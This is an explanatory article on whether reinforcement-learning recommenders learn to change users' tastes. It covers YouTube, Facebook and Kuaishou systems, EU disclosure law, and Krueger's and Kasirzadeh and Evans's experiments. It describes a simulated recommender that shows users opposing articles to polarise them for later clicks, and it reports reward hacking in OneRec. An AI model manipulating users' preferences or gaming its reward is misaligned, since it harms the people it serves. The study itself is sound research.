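Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for a simplified setting with two possible sets of preferences, in which the recommender can cause a permanent change from one to the other with certainty. If the average reward per step after the change exceeds the best average without it by any fixed margin, then every optimal policy makes the change once the horizon is long enough. This meets their definition of an incentive for influence, which requires every optimal policy to make preferences develop differently from how they would if the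 system did nothing. "Doing nothing" is hard to define for a video service, which has to show people something. The theorem also applies only to optimal policies and does not show that a particular learner will find one.

Kasirzadeh and Evans reach the same conditions using a causal diagram. They look for a path from a recommendation to the user's preferences, from those preferences to the user's later responses, and from those responses to reward. If the path exists and some change along it would raise expected reward, they call user tampering "learnable". The shortest path runs from one recommendation to the user's response to the next one, so it needs a horizon of only two steps. For the invented user, the path exists at two steps, but changing the user's preferences loses reward until the horizon exceeds five steps.

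A longer horizon can also remove the incentive to recommend clickbait. Clickbait earns clicks now but erodes people's trust in the service, so a myopic recommender favours it, while one with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

### Russell's argument about predictable users

Stuart Russell's well-known version of the argument adds that recommenders can increase their reward by making users' choices more predictable. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that platforms train recommenders to maximise clicks or engagement, and that theory and simulations suggest these systems do so by gradually changing users' behaviour in this way. People with more extreme views and tastes are more predictable, so one would expect polarisation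 to increase even though the algorithm is politically neutral.

A viewer whose preferences are easier to predict can produce more clicks. If she wants cooking on half her evenings and chess on the other half, and gives no sign of which it will be, a single recommendation succeeds half the time. If she came to want chess every evening, it would succeed every time. But predictability alone is not enough, since a viewer who ignores everything is perfectly predictable and never clicks. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a more general concern that avoids this problem, which is that a machine may gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, much as culture and propaganda have long done for those in power. The user who comes to like B is an example of this, whether or not B is extreme.

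The step from predictable tastes to extreme ones is less secure. Russell bases it on common sense, but it depends on how quickly recommendations can move someone's politics and how much more a partisan clicks than a moderate. If opinions shift slowly, the gain from shifting them could be tiny compared with the gain from working out what each person already likes. A simpler explanation for extreme recommendations is that extreme content may attract more clicks from the start. If B earned 0.6 on its first showing, a myopic recommender would choose it too. The user's taste would still change, and the change would still raise reward, but the later reward would not have affected the choice.

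Russell cites only one paper as evidence for the claim, a 2022 simulation study of preference shifts that Russell co-authored. Russell also testified that secrecy at social media companies prevents the large-scale experiments that would test the hypothesis. In a later statement to senators, Russell lists recommenders that gradually modify people's preferences and personalities among the risks of existing AI systems, without repeating this qualification. The mathematics supports the narrower conclusion that training can reward such changes, but it does not show what deployed systems have learned.

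### Credit from an older policy's logs

The derivation above assumed that the rewards came from the policy in training, but in practice they often come from another policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes on-policy methods, which improve the same policy that generates the data, from off-policy methods, which learn about one policy from data that a different policy generated. The YouTube system had to work off-policy because data arrived every few hours, training updated the policy many times between deployments, and many of the logged recommendations came from other recommenders on the site.

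Without a correction, a policy trained on such logs partly copies them. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old policy showed the worst items most often. Uncorrected training settles on choosing each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy chose it. Here, the best item would get less than 5% and the two middling ones about 14% each. With the correction, the policy converged on the best item. The simulation was stateless, meaning that recommendations did not affect the user, so it tests whether the method finds the best item for a fixed taste.

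The correction multiplies each logged example by an importance weight, which is large for events that are more likely under the new policy π than under the old policy β. The full weight has three parts:

$$\omega_t = \frac{d^{\pi}(s_t)}{d^{\beta}(s_t)} \times \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)} \times \prod_{t' > t} \frac{\pi(a_{t'} \mid s_{t'})}{\beta(a_{t'} \mid s_{t'})}$$

The first ratio compares how often each policy brings users into state s. The second compares how likely each policy is to make the current recommendation. The final product does the same for every later recommendation. The YouTube estimator keeps only the second ratio.

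Chen and colleagues dropped them because the full weight can be enormous. Suppose the old policy showed topic B to the invented user 20% of the time, and the new policy always shows B. To learn what follows an opening B under the new policy, training would need logs in which the old policy showed B nine more times in a row. That happens about once in two million sequences, and each one would get a weight of about two million for those nine steps. The estimate would therefore vary greatly from sample to sample. The shortened weight gives a steadier but biased estimate, and the bias is small as long as the new policy stays close to the old one.

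The remaining ratio had to be estimated, because the YouTube system did not record how likely its various recommenders had been to choose each video, and some of them always made the same choice in the same situation. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a second softmax on the user state to estimate β from the logs. They also capped the ratio at about 20 in their main system so that a rare video that happened to do well could not dominate training.

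The dropped terms affect the incentive because they carry information about the future. Without the product of later ratios, training credits a recommendation with the reward that followed it under the old policies. Dropping the ratio of states also means that training weights user states by how often they occurred under the old policies. If those policies rarely showed B, few users had come to like it.

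We can calculate this effect for the invented user over ten steps. Changing the first recommendation from A to B, while the old policy chooses the other nine, loses 0.2 clicks immediately. It then gains 0.1 clicks each time the old policy shows B, until B reaches its maximum.

| Share of B in the logs | Immediate loss | Later clicks gained | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
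| 20% | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.41 | +0.21 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 |

Always showing B is the best ten-step policy in every row, but showing B first looks worthwhile in the logs only if B makes up more than about 22% of the recommendations in them. Below that share, too little of the benefit is realised for it to appear in the data. So whether logged data reveals the incentive depends on what earlier recommenders showed.

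An on-policy learner that showed B 20% of the time would compute the same small loss from showing B first. But if it starts to show B more, its own returns soon include the benefit, while an off-policy learner with the shortened weight keeps using the old returns until new logs replace them. On YouTube, new logs replaced the old ones in less than a day, although logs from the other recommenders remained in the mixture.

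When a policy has memory, training can create an incentive that does not show in the average. Even when the logs show B only 20% of the time, about a quarter of users will have seen it three or more times by the tenth step, just by chance. These users click B at least 60% of the time, so training favours showing it to them for the immediate reward alone. Suppose the next version of the policy always shows B to these users and still shows it to everyone else 20% of the time. In that version's logs, showing B at the first step gains about 0.45 later clicks, more than twice the immediate clicks it loses. Once the policy shows B to users whose taste for it has already grown, training also favours starting that growth in others. Whether real learners do this has to be tested.

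Researchers have begun to restore some of the missing terms. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* trained a music recommender with up to fifteen of the ratios for present and later recommendations. Its main estimate of reward per session was 0.625 with one ratio, as at YouTube, 0.631 with ten and 0.630 with fifteen. These differences are small and come from offline estimates that rely partly on a model of user feedback. The method capped the combined weight at 0.5, so a sequence that is much more likely under the new policy counts no more than one that is equally likely under both policies. This limits how much credit the extra ratios can restore. Still, this work is moving towards crediting a recommendation with what would follow under the new policy, which would make a real incentive to change users easier to learn.

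All these weights correct for differences in what the policies showed, but not for facts about the user that the record omits. Rawat points out that a causal reading of such data needs further assumptions, in particular that the recorded history accounts for whatever influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. Suppose another recommender on the site showed Nadia chess lessons because she subscribed to a chess magazine. If her user state does not include the subscription, the lessons will wrongly appear to have caused her enthusiasm for chess.

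The earlier formulas treat each recommendation as a single item, but on a page of several videos, a video only needs to appear somewhere. Chen and colleagues therefore add a further correction, multiplying the update by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where K is the number of draws that fill the page. With K = 16, their main setting, the multiplier is close to 16 for a very improbable video, 0.56 for one with probability 0.2, and practically zero for one with probability 0.5. Training raises a promising video's probability quickly until the video is likely to be on the page, and then almost stops. For the invented user, showing both topics on one page could build up a taste for B while losing fewer clicks on A than in the one-item example.

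### Exploring a taste and changing it

A recommender may also give up clicks now for more clicks later even when it doesn't change anyone's taste. Suppose three in eight users already like chess and click 80% of chess lessons, while the rest never click one. A first lesson then earns an average of 0.3 clicks, the same as topic B, while cooking earns 0.5 from everyone. A recommender that can't tell the groups apart might show each user one lesson and continue with chess only if she clicks. Over ten steps, this earns an average of 5.61 clicks, compared with 5.0 for cooking alone. The opening lesson loses 0.2 clicks at first but gains 0.81 later, and REINFORCE credits the lesson with that later gain.

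This is exploration, which is valuable for the information it provides. If the chess fans had already been identified, the trial lesson would be worthless. Changing a taste can increase reward even when there is nothing left to learn. A recommender given the invented user's exact click rates would still get more reward over ten steps by showing B.

The two can look alike in ordinary logs. In the exploration example, no one's taste changes, but the click rate for chess rises from 30% on the first lesson to 80% on later ones because the recommender stops showing lessons to the people who ignored them.

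Exploration also provides the evidence for either strategy. Chen and colleagues kept the most probable videos on the page and filled the remaining places by sampling from the next best candidates. They ruled out completely random videos because these would produce inappropriate recommendations. The sampled videos reveal tastes the system had missed and, over many steps, can also reveal which videos make people click more afterwards. A topic with a very low probability still rarely appears, so its effects on people remain unknown.

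In the Chinese field experiment described earlier, a video platform temporarily boosted bedtime reminders from celebrities, and the extra exposure seems to have worked mainly as exploration. Luo and colleagues call the ordinary feedback "self-censoring" because a system that seldom shows a topic gets little evidence of users' taste for it. If they are right, responses should be largest among the users the system knew least about, and smaller where it was already confident. A change of taste that affected everyone equally would not produce that pattern.

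A more direct test is to randomly vary how many chess lessons each person sees, then apply the same-slate comparison described earlier. If each lesson increases the taste for chess, the share of people who choose chess rises with the number of lessons, including among those who ignored the first one. As before, only ratings can rule out that people discovered a taste they already had.

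## Do deployed recommenders plan ahead, and what must platforms disclose?

Some deployed recommenders have counted rewards that arrive hours or days after a recommendation, and one notification system learned from several weeks of responses. Several of the largest recent systems also use reinforcement learning but score each recommendation by itself, so later rewards play no direct part in training. The period over which a system counts rewards matters because training is unlikely to teach the system to cultivate a taste in users if the rewards come only after that period.

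### YouTube and Facebook in 2018 and 2019

The recurrent YouTube recommender summed rewards over four to ten hours. Chen and colleagues tested changes to it in live experiments lasting several days and judged them mainly by viewing time. Adding exploratory data from 5% of users raised viewing time by 0.07%. Correcting for the older policies in the logs left viewing time about the same, but people viewed 0.53% more videos. The largest gain, 0.85%, came from the correction for showing several videos on one page. In each experiment, however, the old and new versions used the same reward function, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of summing rewards over several hours.

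Another YouTube experiment did compare a long horizon with a short one. In 2019 Ie, Jain and colleagues, in *SLATEQ*, took a myopic ranking model, which orders the videos that other models have proposed, and replaced its estimate of immediate engagement with an estimate of long-term value. There are far too many possible slates to learn a value for each, so they split the value of a slate A into the values of its items:

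$$Q(s,A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i \mid s,A)\,\bar{Q}(s,i)$$

Here P is the probability that the user picks item i from the slate, and Q̄ is the expected engagement from then on if she does. The formula assumes that she picks at most one item and that the items she passes over have no effect on her.

The live system learned Q̄ using SARSA. After each visit, SARSA moves the estimate towards the engagement just observed plus the discounted value of the next page the current policy would show. The recommender then favours the slates with the highest values. For the invented user who could come to like topic B, the estimate would include the benefit of a first B video only to the extent that the current policy went on to show her more B. Repeated rounds of serving and retraining could capture more of that benefit.

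Ie and colleagues capped each user's trajectory at "N days" without giving N, and discounted by elapsed time because visits to the homepage can be far apart. Over three weeks, engagement stayed significantly above that of the myopic control, which used the same input features. This is good evidence that looking further ahead made a difference on a live platform, though it does not show what caused the difference.

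Their simulator modelled taste more explicitly. Whenever a simulated user watched something, her interest in its topic shifted, usually upwards, and some topics had better content than others. Ie and colleagues described a trade-off between immediate engagement and nudging users towards the better topics. The best long-horizon policy produced 5% more engagement per session than the myopic one and recommended items of higher average quality. It could have done so by choosing better items or by moving users to better topics, and we can't tell which from these two measures.

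Facebook used long-horizon learning to decide which notifications to send. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a platform for training such systems, and Rawat calls the paper the clearest public account of the infrastructure they need. For each possible notification, a deep Q-network estimated the total future reward from sending it and from dropping it. The reward counted activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent. The system sent the notification if the estimate for sending exceeded the estimate for dropping by a large enough margin.

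The training data for people who manage Facebook pages covered several weeks. Gauci and colleagues reported improvements in daily, weekly and monthly measures, but gave no figures. They attributed the gains to the model's ability to identify administrators who intended to stay active and would benefit from reminders. If that explanation is right, the system did not need to create the intention to stay active.

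Horizon also includes a tool that checks whether a problem needs reinforcement learning. It looks for a feature of the user's state that the system's actions affect and that also predicts reward. If there is none, a simpler method will do. Kasirzadeh and Evans require a similar causal path for user tampering, but their path runs through the user's preferences, whereas the tool examines recorded features. A feature such as recent activity could pass the check without anyone's preferences changing.

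### What the newest systems optimise

Wang and Arapakis (2025) wrote in *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* that recommenders had not widely adopted online reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns directly from live users. A main reason is that an untrained policy makes poor recommendations, and people may leave before it improves.

Large platforms have since avoided this problem by training a generative recommender on past behaviour first. A generative recommender is usually a transformer that produces a short code for an item, one token at a time, much as a language model produces words. Reinforcement learning then adjusts a model that already works. The Chinese video company Kuaishou described such a system in its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). For a 1% sample of users, OneRec generates 512 candidate videos per user. A separate reward model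 predicts how the user would respond to each candidate and gives it a score r. Training then compares each score with the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes videos with a positive A more probable and the others less probable. The formula does not include what the user does after this video. If the reward model scored the invented user's first response correctly, topic A would get 0.5 and topic B 0.3, and training would favour topic A however much reward topic B might bring later. OneRec is therefore myopic in this respect, even though it uses reinforcement learning.

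*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* makes the same criticism of OneRec and a similar system, OxygenREC, arguing that they learn to agree with a ranking model and do not optimise long-term reward. *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping recommender that serves over 400 million people a day and also gets its reward from a ranking model. Researchers were still using this approach in November 2026, when Zheng, Li and colleagues trained next-item recommenders on scores from a fixed teacher model, using public datasets (*Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, 2026).

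A policy trained with a reward model may learn to score well without pleasing users, which researchers call reward hacking. In one OneRec comparison, a change to training raised the predicted score by 5.6% but time in the app by only 0.04%, and its designers attributed the gap to slight reward hacking. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) cites this risk as a reason to include real user feedback in training. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a two-week production test in which a model that scored better on some offline reward measures did not significantly change the main engagement measures.

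One recent deployed system does sum rewards over many steps. In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a Q-network to maximise predicted satisfaction until the user leaves, then tested it on a video platform. They trained it in a simulator built from an existing model of immediate feedback. At each step, the simulator predicts the user's response and adds it to their recent history.

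The simulator may model a selection effect as a change in taste. Suppose that, in the logs, people who have watched three chess videos usually watch a fourth. The simulator may then predict that anyone who watches three will want a fourth, even if the pattern arose only because those people already liked chess. An agent trained on it could learn to cultivate a taste that real users don't acquire. The agent could also fail to account for a taste that grows between sessions, because every simulated episode ends when the user leaves.

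The July 2026 work on session-level training goes further, but only offline. It defines a session as an unbroken run of recommended music tracks. Each track earns a reward of 1 for a like and up to 0.1 for the share of it the user hears. With a discount factor of 0.9, a track 22 steps later counts about a tenth as much as the current one, so most of the weight falls within about an hour of listening. The estimated reward per session was 0.631, compared with 0.618 for a model trained only to predict tracks that users liked or played in full.

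The researchers also added planning to the choice of each track. A model generated several eight-track continuations, a second model predicted the listener's feedback to each, and the system picked the first track of the continuation with the best predicted feedback. With this procedure, the model trained only on immediate responses became comparable to the one trained by reinforcement learning. A platform could therefore add planning when it serves recommendations, and the discount factor used in training would not reveal it. However, the same feedback model both chose the continuations and graded them, so the gains may partly reflect its errors.

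Recurrent cells are much less prominent in this newer work. OneRec, OneMall and the session-level music recommender are all transformers, and RecoMind's state is a user vector and a list of recent items with feedback. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a descendant of OneRec whose candidates supply 57% of the videos shown on Kwai in Brazil. Even in 2019, the network that Ie and colleagues put into YouTube's ranker was not recurrent. The recurrent systems with published live results are the YouTube recommender and the one on which Chang and colleagues tested recency dropout in 2022. It is unclear from published work whether YouTube still uses its recurrent cell.

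### A session, a day or a month

"Long-term" can describe the period over which training counts reward or the period over which researchers measure the result, and the two are often very different. *AIGQ* (2026), for example, describes a system that suggests searches on the shopping site Taobao. Its reinforcement learning uses rewards based on click-through rates, but the reported results include a 3.73% rise in seven-day user retention.

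Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, took a third approach at Pinterest, a site where people collect images. They used supervised predictions of users' behaviour later in the same day or session rather than REINFORCE, which they consider difficult to train and deploy.

| System | How far ahead training counts reward | Live result |
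|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, YouTube | 4 to 10 hours | Viewing time +0.85% from the best single change |
| Ie and colleagues, YouTube | An undisclosed number of days | Higher engagement throughout three weeks |
| Gauci and colleagues, Facebook page notifications | Weeks of training data; discount factor not given | Daily, weekly and monthly measures improved; no figures |
| *OneRec Technical Report*, Kuaishou | One recommendation | Time in app +0.54% and +1.24% on two feeds in one week |
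| Ben Ayed and colleagues, video platform | Until the user leaves | Videos watched for over ten seconds +15.81% |
| *AIGQ*, Taobao | Clicks on suggested searches | Seven-day retention +3.73% in a thirty-day test |
| Wang and colleagues, Pinterest | The rest of a session or day | Weekly active users +0.1% from rewarding deeper sessions |

The Pinterest system shows how designers can build a longer horizon into the reward. To find behaviour that predicts a lasting return to the platform, the team studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. It compared those who became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks with those who did not. Saving images and exploring a subject in depth were among the best predictors. The team then trained the ranking models to favour images likely to lead to such behaviour. Training does not add up rewards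 over several weeks, but the designers chose the rewards for their association with users' activity over that period.

For one of these rewards, Wang and colleagues doubled the training weight of images that people engaged with outside their established interests, because they believed that new uses of the site help to retain people. They did this with ordinary supervised learning. The share of weekly users with two or more uses rose by 0.18%. People may have discovered interests they already had, so the result is not evidence that their tastes changed.

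A reward of this kind can reverse a myopic learner's choice. If the invented user's first click on B earned double credit, B would score 0.6 on its first showing, compared with 0.5 for A. A one-step learner, which has a discount factor of 0, would then choose B. An outsider therefore needs to know how a platform built its reward as well as how many steps of reward its recommender adds up.

A system's name is also a poor guide to how far ahead it plans. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a Kuaishou system meant to increase the value of viewer-creator relationships. In a test on short videos from November to December 2024, the system raised weekly retention by 0.021%. Two months of retention data cannot establish that viewers' preferences changed, let alone that the effect is lifelong, though a stronger attachment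 to a creator could well be a change of preference.

Short tests can be wrong about even the direction of a long-run effect. When Pinterest first penalized images that people opened and quickly abandoned, the overall figures for its home feed improved. Longer measurement showed that retention and engagement were falling among less active users. The team gave those users a different threshold, and the trend became positive.

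### Why higher engagement does not reveal a change of taste

A randomised test can show that a new policy caused people to watch more or come back more often, but it doesn't rule out most of the other explanations for Nadia's extra chess. When the app sends notifications, a person may also open it more often because her phone prompts her to, even though her preferences haven't changed.

Retention is a further complication because a policy that keeps people who would otherwise have left changes the mix of active users. Following everyone in the original groups only partly solves this problem, since those who leave provide no more clicks.

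Engagement can also stay level while tastes change. If the invented user's liking for B stopped growing at 0.5 clicks, a policy could move her from A to B and end with the same click rate. Platforms that watch only for gains in engagement would miss the shift.

A better test would run the same-slate comparison on both groups after the experiment. Returning both groups to the old recommender would not be enough, because it would show them different pages based on their now different histories. The live results above measure use, and none comes from a same-slate comparison.

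### What European law lets outsiders see

Platforms hold the data for such a test, so outsiders depend on what companies publish or are legally required to disclose. In the European Union, the main law is the Digital Services Act. Article 27 requires online platforms, apart from small companies, to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. The explanation must include the most significant criteria and why some matter more than others. A video service might say that it uses viewing history and predicted interest. The article does not mention the horizon, the discount factor or the reward used in training.

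Under Article 38, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Nadia could switch to a feed that ignores her history, which would stop the service from timing chess lessons to her stage of interest. Switching would not show whether earlier recommendations had changed her, and a feed of popular items may influence her too. The choice is also of little use unless it lasts. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Facebook and Instagram users to a profiled feed after they had chosen another.

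Article 34 comes closest to covering a gradual, unintended preference shift. It requires these large services to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks arising from their design, including their recommenders. The risks include harm to fundamental rights, civic debate, public health, children and mental well-being. A slow change can count even if the company did not intend it, but it must contribute to a risk of this kind. A general drift in users' interests from cooking to chess would therefore probably fall outside the article. Companies must publish their assessments and independent audits, though they may remove confidential information.

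The European Commission has begun to apply these duties to product design. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the Act through addictive features, including endless scrolling, autoplay and a highly personalised recommender. The finding concerned compulsive use and well-being, and a regulator can make that case without proving that users' underlying tastes changed.

Article 40 gives outsiders their best chance of studying preferences directly. Regulators can require a company to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender. Approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, under rules that took effect in October 2025. Examples in the rules include individual histories of what people saw, data used to personalise recommendations and the results of randomised tests. Researchers could use these records to compare people whom a platform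 had randomly assigned to different policies. They could not observe a same-slate test that the platform never ran, and companies can ask for changes to a request to protect security or trade secrets. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included failing to give researchers proper access to public data.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is narrower. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect, and the company need not have intended the harm. The Commission also recognises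 in its guidelines that a system may learn manipulative techniques during training.

An ordinary drift in taste would rarely meet all these conditions. If repeated chess lessons made Nadia fond of chess, a regulator would struggle to identify a deceptive technique, an impaired decision or a significant harm. User tampering that caused serious financial or medical harm would be a stronger case, but the regulator would still have to show that the system used a prohibited technique. Logs of what people saw and clicked would seldom be enough. The regulator would need details of the reward and training method, along with experiments on how the policy behaves when changing the user's preferences no longer increases the reward.

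## When does a learning system act on the incentive?

Training can reward a recommender for changing its users, but the recommender may never learn to do so. Whether it learns depends on the algorithm, the data and the length of training. Researchers have studied these conditions mainly with simulated users. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are merely present, those revealed to the learner, and those the learner pursues. They call an incentive hidden when the learner behaves as if the incentive were absent.

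Hiding an incentive differs from forbidding the behaviour. If the incentive to change Nadia's tastes is hidden from her recommender, the recommender may still change them by accident, and it has no incentive to keep them fixed. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to forbidding all change, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, such as sound arguments.

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an incentive is hidden from a learner. If a recommender never learns to turn viewers into chess fans, its algorithm may be hiding the later reward, but the recommender may also be too small or badly trained, or may have missed the strategy by chance. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tasks simple enough that a learner should act on any incentive its algorithm reveals. They call these tasks unit tests, a programmer's term for a small check on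 one part of a program.

### A game against one's past self

In the first task, the learner guesses two random numbers at every step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the guess for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other number is exactly zero at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and removes the other number's variance from the error at the next step. If that variance is greater than 0.25, the learner can lower its total error by making the world easier to predict. A learner passes the test if it keeps guessing zero.

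The second task is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. The agent receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more at the current step, but cooperating raises the next reward by 1, so cooperation is worthwhile once the discount factor exceeds ½. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −½. Cooperating is like recommending a chess lesson that loses a click tonight but builds an interest in chess that brings more clicks tomorrow. An agent with a discount factor of 0 passes the test by always defecting, because its designers meant it to ignore the future.

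The plain myopic learners, a predictor trained by gradient descent and an agent trained by REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, almost always passed both tests. Many learners failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a common method for tuning a learner's settings. This method trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner was still myopic and was still scored by the same loss or reward.

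Failures were most common with large populations and short intervals. A large population is more likely to include an unusual learner that cooperates, and short intervals give selection more chances to copy it.

One reason Krueger and colleagues suggest for this effect is that selection may depend on performance over a longer period than the single step used in each learner's own training. To isolate the effect of the longer period, they replaced selection with a second layer of REINFORCE that maximised total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

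But population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected agents by their reward from a single step, so the cooperation must have another cause. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so its latest reward already includes the benefit. In one worked example, five agents cooperate and earn 0 each until one switches to defection. Its first defection follows a cooperative move and earns ½, so selection copies it over another agent. One step later, the original defector earns −½, less than any cooperator, because its previous defection lowers its current reward.

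The same correlation can mislead a single agent. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which here estimated the value of each move by averaging the rewards that had followed it. The discount factor was 0, and the agent chose the move with the higher estimate except for occasional random moves. In three of the five runs the paper plots in detail, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Of all 30 agents, 10 mostly cooperated, and the pattern persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps.

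This happens because the agent usually repeats its last move, so most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0, while most of its defections follow defection and earn −½. When a cooperating agent tries defection, it earns ½ once and then −½ each time it repeats it. Its estimate for defection soon drops below its estimate for cooperation, and it goes back to cooperating. In these runs, both estimates hovered around −0.07.

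The Q-learning failures occurred only when Krueger and colleagues gave the agent an artificial memory of defecting after defection and set the initial state to "cooperate". Without a contrived start like this, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that a discount factor of 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it is only weak evidence that ordinary Q-learning often behaves non-myopically.

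The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so cooperating no longer improves its own standing. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of the plain learners, and no Q-learning agent mostly cooperated. It worked less well with ten learners and selection at every step, where cooperation still reached 20%.

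### Twenty learners on a simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then built a small news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and a neural network predicts what the user will click and chooses an article for the top position. Users of that type become more likely to return if the top article interests them and less likely if they dislike it. Their interest in its topic also rises slightly each time, whether or not they liked the article. The network is trained only to predict clicks and has no long-term goal.

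Any recommender on this site will change its audience. Krueger and colleagues tested whether population-based training would increase the change. They ran 20 learners, each with its own copy of the users, and selected for accuracy every ten steps. They repeated this 20 times and compared each trial with one that had the same random seed but no selection.

With selection, the learners became accurate sooner, users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. In a typical run, one type of user dominated the site after a few hundred steps.

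More accurate learners might change their users more just because they choose articles better, so Krueger and colleagues compared learners at the same level of accuracy. Selection was associated with less change in users than plain training when accuracy was below 60%, and with more change when it was above 60%. They conclude that only fairly strong learners act on the incentive. Better prediction alone is unlikely to explain the extra change, but the comparison doesn't identify which recommendations caused it. The result also held only when all types of user started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

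Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift here, and it slowed learning when there was no selection. In the prisoner's dilemma, the copies of the environment all follow the same simple rules, so a learner can move between them without relearning anything. But the news sites become less alike as their users change, so a swap moves a network from the audience it has adapted to onto a different one. A video service that rotated several recommenders among groups of users could have the same problem, since groups that had watched different videos might develop different preferences.

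### A recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans object that these learners differ from the reinforcement-learning recommenders that platforms have begun to use. They start from a causal diagram of such a recommender. Each step has a square for the recommendation, a circle for the recorded state, such as past clicks, and a diamond for the reward. Arrows run from the recommendation to the next recorded state and from there to the reward. A dashed arrow from the state to the next recommendation shows the information the recommender has when it chooses.

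They then add a circle, θ, for the user's interests and opinions, which the record does not fully capture. One arrow runs from θ to the next recorded state, because what people care about affects what they click. Another runs from each recommendation to the next θ, because what people read can affect what they care about. A recommendation can now lead to reward in two ways. It can earn a click from the user as she is, which is what designers want, or it can change θ and so affect her later clicks, which is the path described earlier that can make user tampering learnable.

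Kasirzadeh and Evans also define a recommender as exploiting this possibility if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from the one that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences.

This definition also covers recommenders that do not plan. The invented user from earlier comes to like topic B as she sees more of it. A myopic recommender that happens to show her B several times will keep showing it, because she now clicks it more often than topic A. If her taste could not change, the same recommender would return to A. It therefore meets the definition, even though it never accepted fewer clicks in order to change her taste. A recommender that accepts fewer clicks for a while and recovers them because her taste has changed would be better evidence of tampering in the ordinary sense.

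Their simulation produced this pattern. A recommender makes 30 recommendations in a row to one user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns 1 for each click. Training drew at random from five users, who started with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
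| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, her chance of clicking left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. The same rule applies to right-wing users, with left and right swapped. No click probability can exceed 75%, and centrists do not become polarised. The recommender's state consists of six counts, which record how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked. The state does not include the click probabilities.

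Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999, then ran 10,000 test sessions with each user. With the two left-wing users, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles in the first quarter of the session, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked them. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing articles, which the users now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It also used this strategy with users who were not in its training, including one who started with a 50% chance of clicking left-wing articles and a 5% chance of clicking the others.

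Exploration does not explain the second phase well, because the recommender already had evidence about the user's politics and mostly chose the articles she was least likely to click. The centrist user is a partial control, since the polarisation rule did not apply to that user and the recommender matched their initial preferences. Retraining the recommender with the polarisation rule switched off for everyone would be a fuller control, as the definition of exploitation suggests.

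The size of the polarisation factor determines whether the strategy is worthwhile. If each right-wing article raises the strong-left user's chance of clicking left-wing articles by exactly 10%, showing only left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. Showing seven right-wing articles first would raise that chance to its 75% limit and get about 18 clicks on average. If each right-wing article raised her chance by less than about 2.6%, a recommender that already knew her politics would do best to show no right-wing articles.

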